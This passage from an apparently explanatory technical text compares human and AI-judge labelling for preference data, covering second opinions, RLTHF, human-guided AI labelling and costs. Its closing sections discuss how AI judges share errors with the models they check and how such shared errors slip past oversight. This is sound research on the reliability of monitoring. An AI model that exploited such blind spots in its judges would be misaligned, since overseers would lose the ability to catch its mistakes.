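| A second label only after a disagreement | 7 | 22 | 60 |

When 20% of the model's own labels are wrong, collecting one human label per pair leaves the number of errors unchanged, because people correct 48 of the 60 wrong labels but spoil 48 of the 240 right ones. Asking for a second opinion works best until about a third of the model's labels are wrong. Above that, it is better to collect single labels for more pairs. In the earlier hate-speech experiment, 27.3% of the labels chosen for checking were wrong. At that rate, second opinions would remove about 32 errors and single labels about 22.

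These figures depend on people making independent mistakes. If a persuasive wrong answer fools most readers, a second opinion will usually repeat the first.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

Another way to save money is to let an AI judge label most pairs and send the rest to people. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes earlier methods that learn when to defer to an expert or that escalate a case when the judge's confidence is low. Routing by confidence can miss errors the judge makes with high confidence, just as selection by uncertainty misses the model's confident errors.

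Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to look for the AI judge's mistakes. Each round works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair at the start.
2. A reward model trains on the current labels and scores both responses in each pair. The gap is the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the loser.
3. If the gap is large and positive, the program trusts the label. If it is strongly negative, the program reverses the label without asking anyone.
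4. People label a batch of pairs, starting where the automatic reversals end.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the more trustworthy of the other labels.

People labelled roughly 9,700 pairs (6%) of a conversation dataset and roughly 6,500 pairs (7%) of a Reddit summary dataset. The final reward model then relabelled each full dataset, and the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the result with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judge, preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before DPO.

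| Labels used for DPO | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with some random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after automatic correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than the complete set of human labels in both cases, but its "human" labels came from a corrected version of that set, not from people answering new questions. The researchers trained a reward model on all the recorded human labels, then reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels on conversations and 20% of those on summaries. They treated the corrected labels as the truth and used them as RLTHF's oracle.

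A developer who buys labels for only 6% of the pairs can't make this correction, because it requires labels for the whole dataset. The correction also removes much of the disagreement that makes human labels hard to learn from. The experiment therefore shows that RLTHF can recover a consistent set of labels from a small fraction of them, but real annotators would give noisier answers.

The comparison with random labels also varies both which pairs humans label and how training uses those labels. In a separate test on the conversations, starting from labels by the smaller GPT-4o mini, the full method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. Accuracy reached only 75.7% without human labels, and 75.8% with human labels but without repeating them or dropping unreliable AI labels. The random baseline appears to have lacked both steps, so the comparison can't show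 how much the choice of pairs helped.

### Using human labels to guide AI judges

Liu and colleagues used human labels to find a reward model's mistakes and to show AI judges how to label similar pairs. They started with public preference pairs, most of which included machine-written text. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on human-verified pairs. Let $p$ be the probability it gave to the response that people preferred. For each tested pair, the program retrieved $k$ similar pairs from the unverified pool:

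$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If the reward model gave the right response a 90% chance, the program retrieved one similar pair, and at 60% it retrieved four. If the model was wrong, the program retrieved eight, regardless of the model's confidence. A group of language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples.

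This rule can catch confident errors because it starts from mistakes that people have already exposed, but it can't find kinds of mistakes missing from the human-verified pairs.

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months. Liu and colleagues put the number of fully verified pairs below 500,000, or less than 2% of the final 26 million. At their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, the total would be nearer 100,000, or 0.4%. A second stage labelled and filtered most of the data without people.

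The average score on reward-model benchmarks rose from 71.0 to 79.0 over the eight rounds. In a comparison run without human guidance, language models and the best reward model did the filtering, and the score levelled off at about 74. This is good evidence that a small amount of human labelling can improve a much larger set of AI labels, but weaker evidence about drift, because the responses came from existing datasets rather than from the model in training.

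Labels were much more useful when annotators had help. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the benchmark score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when annotators could consult AI-written guidelines, a search engine and language models.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often different labelling methods agreed with their human-verified labels. People without AI tools agreed with these labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models guided by human examples agreed on 93% and 84%. The comparison favours the AI-assisted methods because people using AI tools had produced the reference labels.

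### When the judge makes the same mistakes

AI labels are much cheaper than human labels. In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume that a human label costs 50 cents and a label from a language model guided by human examples costs 5 cents. They also found language models more efficient and reliable than their human annotators on mathematics and programming. Gruber and colleagues note that a language model can also give a probability for each option, while a person usually picks one.

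The quality of AI labels varies by task. In the RLTHF experiment, GPT-4o's labels worked nearly as well as human labels for summaries, but for conversations, DPO training on them did not improve the model.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it can correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a model mislabels 200 of 1,000 preference pairs, and a judge relabels all 1,000. The table compares three possible judges.

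| Judge | Wrong labels afterwards | Model's own mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 90% accurate, independent errors | 100 | 20 |
| AI, 90% accurate, all errors shared with the model | 100 | 100 |
| Person, 80% accurate, independent errors | 200 | 40 |

The two AI judges are equally accurate, but the second leaves five times as many of the model's own mistakes in place. Training reinforces those mistakes, so a person who is less accurate overall can be the better check.

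AI judges share errors with the models they assess. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

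Adding judges or choosing more expensive ones may help less than expected. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of judge, even at high effort. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), looking for contradictions can't expose an error that the judges share consistently.

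A different model can still be useful. In the earlier test of self-consistent errors, a Llama model seldom repeated a Qwen model's errors. Human annotators aren't always independent of AI. They may copy mistakes from the AI tools they consult, and their preferences may shift towards the outputs of models they use.

If people see only the pairs on which the model and the judge disagree, they will miss the errors that both make. As a small safeguard, RLTHF has people check a sample of the highest-confidence labels. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 of the 161,000 conversations. If a shared error affects one in 200 high-confidence labels, a sample of 160 has only a 55% chance of including an example.
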